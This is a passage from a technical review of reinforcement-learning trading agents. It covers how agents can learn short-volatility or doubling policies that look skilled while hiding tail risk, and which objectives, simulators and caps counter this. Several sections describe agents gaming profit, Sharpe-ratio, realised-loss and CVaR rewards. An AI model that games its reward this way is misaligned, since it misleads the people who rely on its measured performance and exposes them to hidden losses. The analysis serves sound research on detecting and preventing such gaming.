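Wang and colleagues' agents owed most of their success to imitation rather than trial and error. Before the reinforcement learning began, the researchers used hindsight to find the best exit times in past data and trained the network to imitate them. Agents that started this way averaged a return of 37.5 per cent from January 2024 to June 2026, while agents that started from random networks and learned from the reward alone averaged 0.18 per cent. The study therefore shows that an agent can manage a short-volatility position,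 but not that it would have discovered the position for itself.

Some agents that deal in options have reduced tail losses. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen (2026) trained an agent to hedge the positions that a dealer accumulates by filling clients' orders. The agent learned from S&P 500 option data for 1996 to 2017 and was tested on 2018 to 2023, which includes the crashes of February 2018 and March 2020. Its CVaR was 3.1 per cent lower than with delta hedging, and it also did better than a version trained in simulated markets. The reduction in CVaR is small, but it was measured on data that the agent had not trained on, unlike the much better figures in do Carmo's project.

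### Who chose the risk?

These cases differ in how much the agent contributed. An agent can discover a risky policy its designers didn't intend, pick one they offered, or carry out one they had already chosen.

| Agent | Risky behaviour | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedger without a borrowing limit | Bought more shares after losses | Discovered by the agent |
| Hedgers with low CVaR confidence levels | Replaced the hedge with a bet on rising prices | Discovered by the agents, but encouraged by the objective |
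| Hedger in Buehler and colleagues' experiment | Added a profit-seeking bet to the hedge | Discovered by the agent, though the bet may not have been short volatility |
| Hedger with an option to trade | Apparently bought less insurance when it was expensive | The designers imposed the sold straddle, and the agent chose the cover |
| Do Carmo's agent | Mostly sold iron condors | Offered by the designer |
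| *OPHR* | Could buy or sell volatility | Offered by the designers |
| Wang and colleagues' agent | Held short straddles | Imposed by the designers |
| Chen's agent | Held positions created by clients' orders | Imposed by the task, and the agent reduced the tail loss |

The evidence that agents discover doubling is stronger than the evidence that they discover option selling. The doubling hedger was meant to limit its losses and could use only shares and cash, so nobody had given it doubling as a ready-made strategy. But its designers let it borrow without limit, which no real lender would do. None of the agents that could trade options is known to have chosen, against its designers' intentions, to sell options without protection on a scale that could ruin it.

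These experiments all used simulated markets or historical prices, so none of them recorded a loss of real money. They show what training can produce, but not how often such a policy reaches a live market or whether a risk manager would catch it first. Firms have little reason to publish real losses of this kind, so research papers would be a poor place to look for them.

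## Can a reward computed from profits alone rule these policies out?

A reward that depends only on profits gives the same score to any two agents with the same profits, even if one is skilled and the other takes hidden tail risk. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows that risky policies can produce the record of a skilled trader uncomfortably often. The paper is about how hedge fund managers are paid, but much of its argument also applies to an agent that trains on a record of returns.

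### An unskilled trader with a perfect record

Foster and Young's trader has no skill, meaning that he can't on average beat a benchmark such as a government bond or a share index. He wants to show investors m times what the benchmark would have earned them, so he sells binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a chosen event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

Suppose he has $100 million and wants to beat the benchmark by 10 per cent this year, so m is 1.1. He picks an event with a probability of 1 − 1/m, or 9.1 per cent. At a fair price, an option that pays $1 if the event happens sells for 9.1 cents. He sells 110 million of them and collects $10 million. He now has $110 million, enough to pay every claim, so he needs no loan and no margin. Ignoring interest, he finishes the year either 10 per cent ahead or with nothing, and

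chance of finishing ahead = 1/m = 1/1.1 ≈ 90.9%

If he does the same every year, the chances multiply. Ten years at 10 per cent make a multiple of 1.1^10, or 2.59, so he has a 1/2.59 chance of getting through all ten:

| Excess return each year | Multiple after ten years | Chance of imitating it for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 82% |
| 5% | 1.63 | 61% |
| 10% | 2.59 | 39% |
| 20% | 6.19 | 16% |

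Modest, believable results are the easiest to imitate. More frequent reports don't help investors, because 120 monthly gains of 0.8 per cent compound to the same factor of 2.59 and are just as easy to fake.

At fair prices he can't improve on these odds. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that a player in a fair game whose wealth can't fall below zero has at most a 1/m chance of ever multiplying it by m. A good record is therefore some evidence of skill. Suppose 10 managers in 100 can reliably earn the extra 10 per cent and the other 90 all imitate them. After ten years about 35 imitators still have perfect records, as do the 10 skilled managers. An investor who picks one of these 45 at random has a 22 per cent chance of finding a skilled manager. An imitator's chance of survival drops below 5 per cent only after 32 years.

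The argument assumes that the trader can sell such options at a fair price or better. Foster and Young use the standard option-pricing model to show that he can often do better, because a market that tends to rise makes some options less likely to pay out than their prices imply. If the true chance of a payout were 7 per cent instead of 9.1, he would have a 48 per cent chance of lasting ten years. He also doesn't need a market in binary options. Foster and Young point out that selling one ordinary call and buying another with a slightly higher strike price has nearly the same effect.

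Investors must also be unable to see what the manager does between reports. He could sell options that expire the same day and hold only the benchmark for the rest of the year, so a list of his positions on 31 December would show nothing but the benchmark. Even a manager who sincerely believes he can outsmart the market exposes investors to the same losses by trading this way, and an agent can learn the policy without any concept of imitating anyone.

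### Bonuses, clawbacks and penalties

Hedge funds commonly charge "two and twenty", a yearly fee of 2 per cent of the fund plus 20 per cent of any profit above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculate that with a $100 million fund, a risk-free rate of 5 per cent and an excess return of 10 per cent, the skilled manager earns over $80 million in fees in ten years. The imitator adds nothing on average but can still expect over $40 million, after allowing for the chance of a crash.

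One remedy is to hold back the bonus until the end of the ten years. Foster and Young give the imitator's expected bonus in this case as $43.3 million, but that appears to be what he receives if the fund survives. Multiplied by the fund's 38.6 per cent chance of survival, it comes to about $16.7 million. He can also expect about $24 million in yearly fees, so he still expects roughly $41 million in total. Delay fails because the faked returns compound, and the larger final bonus makes up for the smaller chance of collecting it.

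A clawback, which takes back earlier bonuses after a loss, has much the same effect as a delay and can reduce the manager's bonuses to zero but no further. A high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund reaches a new peak, doesn't constrain him. If he uses a safe bond as the benchmark, his fund reaches a new peak every year until it crashes.

Even if he must invest his own money, he still profits on average from selling options. At fair prices, his stake loses nothing on average from the sales, and he collects fees on everyone else's money. Foster and Young find that his expected final wealth is 1/m of the skilled manager's, with or without such a stake.

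Penalties can deter him, but they deter the skilled manager at exactly the same point. Suppose each must deposit $10 million and forfeit it if the fund crashes. The skilled manager never forfeits it, but he could have multiplied that money by 2.59 himself, so he won't take the job for less than

$10 million × (2.59 − 1) = $15.9 million

more than the deposit would earn in the benchmark. The imitator gives up no such opportunity, but he has a 61.4 per cent chance of losing the deposit. To break even, his fee when he succeeds must be

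$10 million × 0.614 / 0.386 = $15.9 million

Any penalty large enough to keep the imitator out therefore keeps out the skilled manager too. This result assumes that both care only about average wealth. A more cautious imitator would drop out sooner, although Foster and Young suggest that he could spread his risk over several funds with independent bets. The result also assumes that the skilled manager could earn the same return on his own money, which may be untrue if he needs a large fund to trade at all.

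A later version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), concludes in its abstract that unskilled managers can exploit any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, but that some performance measures can't be gamed. The difference between pay and measurement matters for training, where a reward is a number and no one is paid.

### Raw profit

An agent whose reward is its full profit or loss gains nothing on average from imitation. In a single year, the trader with $100 million has a 90.9 per cent chance of gaining $10 million and a 9.1 per cent chance of losing $100 million, so his average profit is zero. He makes money under the fee contracts because he shares in the gains and escapes most of the losses.

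This is only a partial defence. With fair prices, the average profit is zero however many options the agent sells, so a reward based on raw profit gives it no reason to sell fewer. If buyers overpay even slightly, the best policy is to sell as many as the environment allows. If the agent trains on one ten-year history, there is a 39 per cent chance that the history contains no crash, in which case an agent that only imitates skill earns the full reward for it.

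### The Sharpe ratio

Dividing by the standard deviation, as the Sharpe ratio does, seems like the obvious way to discourage risk. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) asked what payoff would have the highest Sharpe ratio if a manager had no skill but could trade any option.

Their proof compares the true probability of each market outcome with its price, the cost of a contract that pays $1 only in that outcome. Ignoring interest, these prices add up to 1. A crash usually costs more than its probability, because people pay extra for protection. Borrowing to enlarge a position doesn't change its Sharpe ratio, so the proof can fix the average excess return and look for the payoff with the smallest variance that costs nothing to set up. The answer is

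payoff = average + c × (1 − price / probability)

where c is a positive constant that makes the total cost zero. Since price divided by probability can't be negative, the payoff can never exceed the average plus c. But in a severe crash the ratio may be very large, and so may the loss. To maximise the Sharpe ratio, the manager gives up the largest gains and sells insurance where it is most overpriced.

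An example with three outcomes and invented numbers shows the shape:

| | Boom | Normal | Crash | Average | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 70% | 5% | | | |
| Price of $1 | $0.15 | $0.70 | $0.15 | | | |
| Index, excess return | +20% | 0% | −20% | 4% | 10.2% | 0.39 |
| Highest-Sharpe payoff | +10.7% | +4% | −29.3% | 4% | 8.2% | 0.49 |

The second portfolio has the same average return as the index and a modestly higher true Sharpe ratio, but it loses nearly 50% more in a crash. If a record happens to contain only booms and normal periods, in their usual proportions, the second portfolio's Sharpe ratio is 1.96, more than three times the index's 0.60.

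In a more realistic model, Goetzmann and colleagues start with an index that has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.631. The best possible payoff raises this to 0.748, and a manager can reach 0.743 by selling two kinds of option. For each dollar in the index, he sells 0.77 calls with a strike price 12 per cent above today's level and 2.58 puts with a strike price 12 per cent below it. If the index falls by more than 12 per cent, he loses $3.58 for each further dollar it drops.

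The best payoff doesn't always have a long left tail. Goetzmann and colleagues give one distribution of market returns for which it cuts off both tails. The gain also depends on how often returns are measured. With monthly returns, the Sharpe ratio in their example rises only from 0.192 to 0.194, so an agent would gain little from the tail if its reporting period were short and its data included every crash.

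The Sharpe ratio also understates real skill. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the firms in each industry will do better over the next year. In data for 1981 to 1999, buying those firms and selling the others short gained 64 per cent a year on average and never had a losing year. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was only 4.26 because its gains varied from year to year, while a player of the toy game who hasn't yet had the crash has an infinite Sharpe ratio.

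A manager can also raise the Sharpe ratio by changing how much he borrows in response to his past results. If his average excess return so far is negative, the best plan is to borrow as much as possible, because very large future returns make the earlier losses negligible by comparison. In one example, 40 per cent of the period has passed and the manager's best achievable ratio from then on is 0.6. With extreme borrowing, he can expect a ratio of about 0.43 for the whole period, however badly he started. As with a doubling policy, a losing trader who follows this rule takes larger positions, but the rule doesn't set a stake to recover each loss.

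### A Sharpe ratio for every step

A Sharpe ratio needs a series of returns, whereas a learning agent usually gets a reward at each step. John Moody and Matthew Saffell developed a version for this purpose, the differential Sharpe ratio. It keeps a running average A of returns and a running average B of squared returns, and rewards the agent for how much the latest return R would change the ratio:

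D = [B × (R − A) − ½ × A × (R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

The first term raises the reward when R is above average. The second lowers it when R is a large gain or a large loss, because either adds to the variance.

Suppose an agent's returns have averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so A is 1 and B is 1.25. Its rewards for various new returns are:

| Latest return | Reward |
|---|---|
| −2 | −41 |
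| 0 | −5 |
| 1 | +1 |
| 1.25 | +1.25 |
| 2.5 | −5 |
| 4 | −29 |

A gain of 2.5 scores as badly as no gain. The reward is highest for a gain of B/A, here 1.25, so an agent with a smooth record has good reason to sell its chance of a large gain and keep the premium. This reward therefore encourages, at each step, the capped upside from Goetzmann and colleagues' proof.

The cap matters much less for ordinary daily trading. If daily returns average 0.05 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the reward keeps rising until the day's return reaches about 20 per cent. The cap tightens as the record of returns becomes smoother, and a short-volatility policy produces a smooth record.

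The differential Sharpe ratio penalizes a crash heavily because its formula squares the loss. In the first example, a loss of 150 gives a reward of about −91,500. The ratio may therefore be quite a good defence when the training data includes crashes, provided that the designer doesn't clip such extreme values to keep learning stable. If the data contains no crash, the ratio rewards the smooth record even more strongly than raw profit does.

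### A penalty on realised losses

Some designers might prefer to penalize losses and leave large gains alone. But if the reward counts only closed trades, the agent can avoid the penalty by never closing a losing position.

Suppose an agent bought 10 shares at $100 and the price is now $90. At the next step it will be $100 or $80 with equal probability, and the episode will end. The agent can sell, hold or buy 10 more shares. If it still has shares, it sells them at $100 but keeps them open at $80. From this point on, the average results are:

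| Action at $90 | Change in the position's value | Reward from closed trades, losses counted double | Reward from all changes in value, losses counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 10 | $0 | −200 | 0 |
| Hold 10 | $0 | 0 | −50 |
| Buy 10 more | $0 | +50 | −100 |

Under the first reward, buying more shares scores highest. If the price rises, the agent makes a $100 profit on its 20 shares, and if the price falls, its $300 loss is never counted in the reward. Selling would score −100 even without the double counting, so the penalty meant to make the agent careful doubles its reason to avoid selling.

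The last column marks the position to market, revaluing it at the current price after every step. The fall from $100 to $90 has already counted against the agent, so holding on can't avoid that penalty. Buying more makes both possible changes larger, and because losses count double, it becomes the worst action.

If the designer keeps the first reward but closes all positions when the episode ends, selling and holding both average −200 and buying more averages −250. This also works here, but in a long episode an agent can still postpone a loss for some time, and a method that discounts later rewards will encourage it to do so.

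Marking to market counts only losses that prices already show. In a calm market, a sold put shows a steady marked profit and brings no penalty. A trader who doubles her bet after each loss also avoids a penalty if all her losing runs have ended before she ran out of money. Revaluing her position would show the temporary losses but not the longer run that would have ruined her.

### A measure that resists gaming

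The four researchers behind *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* later proposed a manipulation-proof performance measure. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, gives it as

Θ = 1 / ((1 − γ)Δt) × ln( average of [(1 + r) / (1 + r_f)]^(1 − γ) )

Here r is the return in each period, r_f is the risk-free rate, Δt is the length of a period in years, and γ is the investor's dislike of risk, which is 2 or 3 in the original examples. The result is roughly the guaranteed yearly return above the risk-free rate that the investor would find as good as the actual record.

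With γ at 3, the formula averages one over the square of each period's growth relative to the risk-free asset. A year that beats it by 10 per cent contributes 0.83 to the average and a year that ends with half as much contributes 4. A higher average means a lower score. Nine of the good years and one of the bad give

Θ = −½ × ln( (9 × 0.826 + 4) / 10 ) ≈ −6.7% a year

although the average excess return is +4 per cent and the Sharpe ratio is about 0.2. If the fund loses everything in any year, Θ is minus infinity, so Foster and Young's imitator gets the worst possible score once he has crashed.

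The measure removes two of the incentives that distort the Sharpe ratio. Extra gains always raise the score, so the agent has no reason to sell them off. Each period also adds its own term to the average regardless of earlier results, so a bad start gives the agent no reason to borrow more. A loss lowers the score by more than an equal gain raises it, so fair gambles reduce the score on average. An agent could still raise its score by selling options if the premium more than compensates for the risk at the chosen γ, which is reasonable if γ reflects how much risk the owners of the money can bear.

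Maillard's calculations suggest that a γ of 2 or 3 is mild. With γ at 3 and monthly returns that have a standard deviation of 6 per cent (20.8 per cent a year), the penalty for risk is about 6.5 per cent a year. Skewing the returns towards losses by one unit of the usual skewness measure adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year. The penalty grows quickly with volatility and γ, and his distributions don't include the sudden ruin of a fully committed option seller. Still, a designer who wanted to discourage policies with moderately bad tails would probably need a higher γ.

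For ten years without a crash, each returning 10 per cent above the risk-free rate, Θ is ln(1.1), or 9.5 per cent, whatever the value of γ. The skilled manager and the imitator both get this score, and Capital Decimation Partners would also have got a flattering score for most of its calm years. "Manipulation-proof" means that gambling doesn't raise the score on average across all possible outcomes. But when Θ is computed from a single record, a crash that didn't occur contributes nothing to the sum.

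### Moving the date of payment

*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) is the main reply to Foster and Young's pessimism about pay. In its model, investors learn about a manager's skill from her returns and give her more money when she seems skilled. She can secretly add any gamble that is worth zero on average. In a simplified version where she cares about her current return and the reputation it brings, her best choice is to sell disaster insurance and add random noise to the premium so that investors can't work out what she did.

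The manager gambles because her future earnings can rise more than proportionally with her reputation. Suppose a manager with an average reputation earns 1, one with twice that reputation earns 3, and one with none earns nothing. If the average manager takes a fair gamble between doubling her reputation and losing it, she earns 1.5 on average, so she should take it. Makarov and Plantin find that the temptation is stronger if skill earns high profits relative to the risk, if it works as well on a large fund as on a small one, and if the manager is impatient. They expect it to be especially strong for "fallen stars", who showed early promise and then had disappointing returns.

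Makarov and Plantin's contract relies on returns eventually revealing true skill, so that gambling misleads investors only for a time. It defers the manager's pay to dates that depend on her cumulative performance, and adjusts the promised amount so that she never does better by leaving. In the model, this completely removes the incentive to gamble. Foster and Young asked a different question, whether a contract could keep unskilled managers out, so the two results don't conflict. The contract requires everyone to wait long enough for returns to reveal skill, which could take decades by the arithmetic above.

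Impatience has a close counterpart in training. Many algorithms discount later rewards, and this alone can make bad insurance look good. Take the earlier insurance contract, with its premium of 1 and expected claim of 1.51, but make the claim due after 100 steps. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the agent values the sale at

1 − 1.51 × 0.99^100 ≈ +0.45

and prefers it to the safe action's 0.2. A designer could follow Makarov and Plantin's idea loosely by withholding the premium until the contract settles, which would make its value negative again. The date would vary with the agent's positions instead of its performance, so this borrows only part of their contract.

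### How a designer differs from an investor

Foster and Young's case against penalties depends on skilled managers being free to refuse the job if the penalties are too harsh. A trained agent puts up no money and can't refuse, so this limit on penalties doesn't apply to training. Its designer can set the reward for ruin at −1,000 or −1,000,000 without driving away a better agent, though extreme values may make training unstable.

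A designer can also repeat the test. An investor sees one history per manager, and the imitator has a 39 per cent chance of getting through it. He has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five independent simulated decades. A designer who can run thousands of them will see the crashes and can estimate how often they happen. Positions are easier to check too, because a simulator can log every trade, including options that the agent opens and closes within a day. For the same reason, Foster and Young recommend that skilled managers reveal more about their strategies and risks, but a manager may fear that competitors will copy him.

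These advantages shrink when the agent is trained and judged on the same few years of historical prices, because its designer then learns little more from the profits than an investor would. Simulated markets help only if they include the event that the agent is selling protection against. If the simulator leaves that event out, the agent will pass any number of runs, though the contracts it sold would still appear in its position log.

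## Which changes to objectives, training data and tests reduce the risk?

A better objective can train an agent to avoid rare losses that appear in its training data, but most objectives don't help with losses missing from that data. Position caps, purchased protection and inspection can help even when the data contain no crash, though they reduce profit or take extra work. Most of the evidence comes from hedging experiments, so it's less clear how well these remedies would work for an agent that trades freely for profit.

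### CVaR on the toy game

The toy game pays +1 with probability 0.99 and loses 150 with probability 0.01. A lower confidence level mixes the rare loss with more of the ordinary gains, so the game's CVaR falls quickly:

| Confidence level | Calculation | Average loss | In a crash-free sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 150 | 150 | gain of 1 |
| 95% | (0.01 × 150 − 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 | 29.2 | gain of 1 |
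| 50% | (0.01 × 150 − 0.49 × 1) / 0.5 | 2.02 | gain of 1 |

If the training data contain crashes at the right rate, an agent that minimises CVaR at any of these levels will take the safe action, which pays 0.2. If the data contain no crashes, it will take the risky action at every level.

The confidence level matters more when the rare loss is 50, because that game is worth playing on average. An agent then plays if its confidence level is below about 36 per cent and takes the safe action if it is higher. Taking the safe action gives up an average of 0.29 per step.

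CVaR at the 95 per cent level also equals the average loss if the crash were 20 times as likely:

0.20 × 150 − 0.80 × 1 = 29.2

*Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) describes a class of risk measures this way, as the worst average over a set of altered probabilities. The last column of the table never changes because multiplying a probability of zero by twenty still gives zero.

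Developers can also get CVaR wrong in code. Some papers define it as the average of all losses at least as large as the value-at-risk. In the toy game, the 95 per cent value-at-risk is a gain of 1, and every outcome is at least that bad, so this definition averages everything and gives 0.51 instead of 29.2. The two definitions agree when outcomes vary continuously, as in most market simulators. Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, use a formula that works in both cases:

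score = b − (average shortfall below b) / (tail share)

Here b is the threshold where the worst outcomes begin. In the toy game, b is 1, the average shortfall is 0.01 × 151 = 1.51 and the tail share is 0.05, so the score is 1 − 1.51/0.05 = −29.2.

### What CVaR recommends after a loss

The same formula may help explain why the hedger that François and colleagues trained on CVaR learned a doubling strategy. Far below the threshold b, a dollar of further loss counts as much as a dollar recovered, so the agent has no aversion to risk. Suppose b is −10 and the agent is already down 30. If it takes a bet with an even chance of gaining 16 or losing 14, it will finish at −14 or −44. Its average shortfall below b is then 19, compared with 20 if it does nothing, so it takes the bet.

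If the agent had recalculated CVaR when it was down 30, it would have rejected the bet, because the worst 5 per cent of outcomes would all be −44. Coache and Jaimungal call this problem time inconsistency and avoid it by applying the risk measure again at every step, which is much more cautious. Over 100 steps of the toy game, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of episodes is about 421, while applying CVaR separately at each step gives 100 × 29.2, or 2,920. An agent scored this way would refuse many bets whose losses its owners could easily bear.

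Exponential utility, which Buehler and colleagues used in their hedging experiments, removes the incentive to gamble after a loss. Past losses multiply the score of every available action by the same factor, so they don't change which action is best. Cherrat and colleagues show that the best policy for this objective depends only on the market and the agent's holdings, while the best policy for CVaR generally depends on past profits too. But exponential utility gives an agent no reason to avoid selling insurance that looks profitable from the start.

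### Logarithmic wealth

Another option is to reward the agent for the change in the logarithm of its wealth:

reward = ln(wealth now / wealth one step ago)

A 10 per cent gain scores +0.095, a 50 per cent loss scores −0.693, and losing everything scores minus infinity. The table applies this to the game with a rare loss of 50, for an agent that can choose its stake as a share of its wealth:

| Gain in a calm step | Loss in a crash | Average profit per step | Average log reward |
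|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25% | 0.25% | +0.0021 |
| 0.98% | 49% | 0.48% | +0.0029 |
| 1.5% | 75% | 0.74% | +0.0009 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.98% | −∞ |

An agent that maximises average profit would choose the last row and eventually go bankrupt. The logarithmic reward is highest in the second row, where the average profit is about half as large. This reward also discourages doubling the stake after a loss. An agent that always stakes the same share of its wealth bets less after a loss, and under the logarithmic reward its best stake on a fair coin is zero.

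Even so, the best stake in the table loses almost half of the agent's wealth in a crash. The logarithmic reward is the manipulation-proof measure with γ set to 1, which is more tolerant of risk than the values of 2 or 3 in the measure's original examples. In crash-free data, the reward rises with the stake. Training software also can't handle a reward of minus infinity, so a designer has to substitute a finite number. If that number is −1, the ruinous stake in the last row scores +0.0096, the highest of the four.

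### Dampened rewards for market makers

Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, took a more direct approach and reduced the reward for gains on positions the agent was holding. Their agent was a market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and sell a share and earns the gap between the two prices. If more people sell to it than buy from it, it accumulates shares and may start betting on their price. They tried three rewards:

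- **Plain profit:** trading gains plus inventory × price change.
- **Symmetric dampening:** the same, but with both gains and losses on inventory reduced by a share η.
- **Asymmetric dampening:** only the gains on inventory reduced by η, with losses counted in full.

Suppose the agent holds 100 shares and η is 0.6. If the price rises by 10 cents, the $10 gain counts as $4 under either kind of dampening. If the price falls by 10 cents, the $10 loss counts as $4 under symmetric dampening and $10 under asymmetric dampening.

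Spooner and Savani used order data for ten shares from January to August 2010. They report that rewarding plain profit often made learning unstable, while asymmetric dampening produced steadier learning and higher, more consistent returns. They wanted to discourage speculation rather than prevent crashes, and eight months of data is too little to show much about rare losses.

Still, this is one of the few changes to the reward that could work without a crash in the data. If the toy game's +1 counts as a gain on a position, dampening reduces it to 1 − η, and the agent prefers the safe 0.2 once η exceeds 0.8. Discouraging doubling takes less dampening. A gambler who can cover ten bets wins an average of about 5 on the last toss of a successful round, but she nets only 1 after her earlier losses. Her average reward in rounds without ruin is therefore about 1 − 5η, which is negative once η exceeds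 0.2.

However, asymmetric dampening discourages all holdings. With η above 0.8, the agent would also reject a trade that paid 1 at every step and had no crash risk. This restriction is reasonable for a market maker, who doesn't need to hold shares for long, but it would make an ordinary investor nearly useless.

### A penalty for falling too far behind

After finding that their earlier agent doubled, François and colleagues added a penalty to the objective of the agent that could trade options. If ρ is the usual risk measure, the agent minimises

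ρ(final hedging loss) + λ × P(shortfall ever exceeds the initial portfolio value)

The shortfall on any day is the current value of the straddle the agent must cover, minus the value of its hedging portfolio. The portfolio starts at about $7.55 on average, so the penalty applies if the shortfall ever exceeds that amount, even if the agent recovers later.

This penalty applies to doubling well before ruin. Suppose a gambler can cover ten bets and is penalized if she is ever down by more than 15. She is penalized after five tails in a row, which happens in 1 round in 32, but ruined in only 1 round in 1,024, so the training data will contain about 32 penalties for every ruin. Selling puts may give no such warning, since the position can show a steady profit until the day of the crash.

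François and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for λ and chose 1. At that value, the shortfall exceeded the limit on fewer than 25 of every 100,000 simulated paths, whichever risk measure they used. The penalty had little effect on the agent trained on squared error, but without it, the agent trained on CVaR was more likely to fall far behind. They also found almost no correlation between the hedging option's risk premium and how much of the option the agents held, which suggests that the agents hadn't learned to collect the premium.

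These results are encouraging, but the penalty probably wasn't their only cause. The agent also had an extra hedging instrument and a rule against very small trades. The breach rate was lowest at λ = 1 rather than at 1.5, so differences between training runs may also have affected the comparison.

The penalty counts breaches without measuring their size, so a shortfall of $8 is penalised as much as one of $800. With λ at 1, a 1 per cent chance of a breach adds only 0.01 to a CVaR score of about 0.5, and an agent would accept that chance for a slightly better CVaR. The count also doesn't change when the agent adjusts a trade very slightly, so gradient-based training needs a smoothed version. The paper doesn't separately measure how much the penalty reduces profit.

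### Removing expected profit from the simulator

The reweighting that Buehler and colleagues proposed, described earlier, changes the simulated market so that speculation no longer pays.

In the game with a rare loss of 50, this means raising the probability of that loss from 1 per cent to 1/51, or 1.96 per cent, so that the average gain is zero. The agent then has no reason to play unless it can use the game to hedge another risk.

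When trading has costs, Buehler and colleagues need to remove only the expected gains that exceed them. They tested this on 100,000 simulated 30-day paths for the Euro Stoxx 50, a European share index, and options on it. After reweighting, the expected gain from each option was within its trading cost. They then doubled the costs and trained another network to look for profitable bets. Its gains clustered close to zero.

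François and colleagues object that removing only formal statistical arbitrages may not stop speculation. The agent they trained at the 50 per cent confidence level was plainly speculating, but its extra trades had a slightly positive CVaR and so did not meet the formal definition of a statistical arbitrage.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because Buehler and colleagues use a different definition. They remove every strategy with a positive average gain after costs, which would include trades like these. François and colleagues also didn't train an agent on reweighted paths, so they haven't shown that the speculation survives reweighting. But reweighting removes the reward for gambling without adding a penalty, so an agent trained on CVaR with a confidence level near zero would be nearly indifferent between hedging and making fair bets. Using a high confidence level as well should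 fix this, because fair bets that don't offset any existing risk can only make CVaR worse.

Removing expected profit also removes any profit the agent could have earned from real opportunities. That's often acceptable for a hedger, but not for an agent whose job is to make money. Reweighting also can't add a crash that no simulated path contains. In a crash-free sample of the toy game, every path shows a gain, and Buehler and colleagues prove that no finite best strategy exists in such a market. The network would keep raising its stake, which would at least alert its developers. Ordinary calm data include small losses, so the same problem could easily go unnoticed there.

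### Training on real market history

Chen used the dealer's hedging agent described earlier to test whether an agent can learn something from real market history that it can't learn from simulators. The agent's training data included the dot-com crash and 2008. Over the 2018–2023 test period, its average loss in the worst 5 per cent of 40-day episodes was 77.7, which was 3.1 per cent lower than the 80.2 for delta hedging.

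Chen also trained the same kind of agent in other markets and tested every version on the same period. The table uses three training runs for each, so the figure for real history differs slightly from the one above:

| Training market | Tail loss compared with delta hedging |
|---|---|
| Historical prices and option quotes | 3.3% lower |
| Historical prices, with options valued by a formula | 1.9% lower |
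| Simulated prices with changing volatility | 1.1% lower |
| Simulated prices with the test period's average volatility | No change |
| Simulated prices with the training period's average volatility | 1.0% higher |

Training on historical prices seems to account for much of the improvement. Knowing the test period's average volatility in advance didn't help, probably because a simulator with constant volatility has no crashes or long turbulent periods. The agent trained on historical prices kept a small position that gained when the market fell, and usually increased it after a fall.

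That insurance lowered average profit by 0.65 per episode. The agent's tail loss was 8.9 per cent lower than delta hedging's in volatile falling markets, but 9.9 per cent higher in volatile rising markets and 7.4 per cent higher in calm rising ones. A sudden recovery after a crash could therefore hurt this agent more than a delta hedger.

A much simpler rule, hedging 97 per cent of the usual amount, reduced the tail loss by 1.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the agent, and slightly raised average profit. The best simple rule achieved about half of the agent's improvement without lowering average profit.

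The test period is also short for measuring crashes. Chen's 95 per cent confidence interval, which accounts for many episodes sharing the same few months of history, runs from 2.1 points worse than delta hedging to 8.1 points better. The result is promising but could be luck. It also provides little evidence on whether crash data would stop an agent from selling insurance, because this agent could trade only the index.

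### Oversampling rare events

Training on CVaR uses data inefficiently, because only the worst few episodes affect each update. Cherrat and colleagues say it multiplies the data needed by one divided by the tail share, which is 20 at the 95 per cent level and 100 at the 99 per cent level. Chen's agents also had trouble at the 99 per cent level. Training on value-at-risk improved it by only 0.4 per cent on average, and at least one run did worse than delta hedging.

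A designer can create crashes more often in training and then correct for the extra ones with importance weights. For the toy game, the steps are:

1. Simulate a crash in 20 per cent of steps instead of 1 per cent.
2. Let the agent act, and record the results.
3. Weight each result by its true probability divided by its sampling probability. A crash gets 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, and a calm step gets 0.99/0.80 = 1.2375.
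4. Sort the results from worst to best and keep the worst ones until their weights make up 5 per cent of the total.
5. Change the policy to reduce the weighted average loss in that group.
6. Sample more often from the conditions that produced the worst results, recalculate the weights, and repeat.

The weighted average for playing is still −0.51, so the extra crashes don't distort it, but its standard deviation per step drops from about 15 to 3.5. The agent therefore needs about 100 plays instead of 1,800 to distinguish the game from the safe action at two standard errors.

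In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg and colleagues combined this kind of sampling with a training schedule that starts with nearly all episodes and gradually concentrates on the worst ones. An agent that learns only from its worst episodes may never learn from a good strategy, because the episodes in which the strategy worked aren't among the worst. While the schedule shifts, the sampler keeps supplying difficult conditions. They tested the method on a maze, a driving game and a computing task, but not on trading.

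Cherrat and colleagues' newer method learns the whole distribution of profits and losses once, then applies whichever risk measure the user chooses, which saves a lot of retraining. It also turns CVaR training into a series of ordinary average-reward problems. In their tests, one version came within 2 per cent of the best solutions they could calculate. But the agent still needs to see crashes to learn the worst part of the distribution.

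Importance weights also require the true crash rate, which nobody knows for a real market. If the designer assumes 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the toy game's average reward appears to be 0.245 per step, and the agent prefers playing it to the safe action. If she leaves the weights out, the average falls to −29.2, and the agent will also reject the good game, in which a crash loses 50. With the right weights, oversampling takes more computing time but doesn't reduce profit. It can still miss any kind of crash that the designer didn't put in the simulator.

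Long episodes need more care because the weights multiply from step to step. Over 100 steps, raising the crash rate to 2 per cent gives a mean squared weight of about 1.7, while raising it to 20 per cent gives nearly 700 million. At 20 per cent, a few episodes would determine almost everything the agent learned.

### Caps on leverage

A cap limits losses whether or not the training data include a crash. François and colleagues limited their hedgers to

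shares held ≤ (portfolio value + B) / share price

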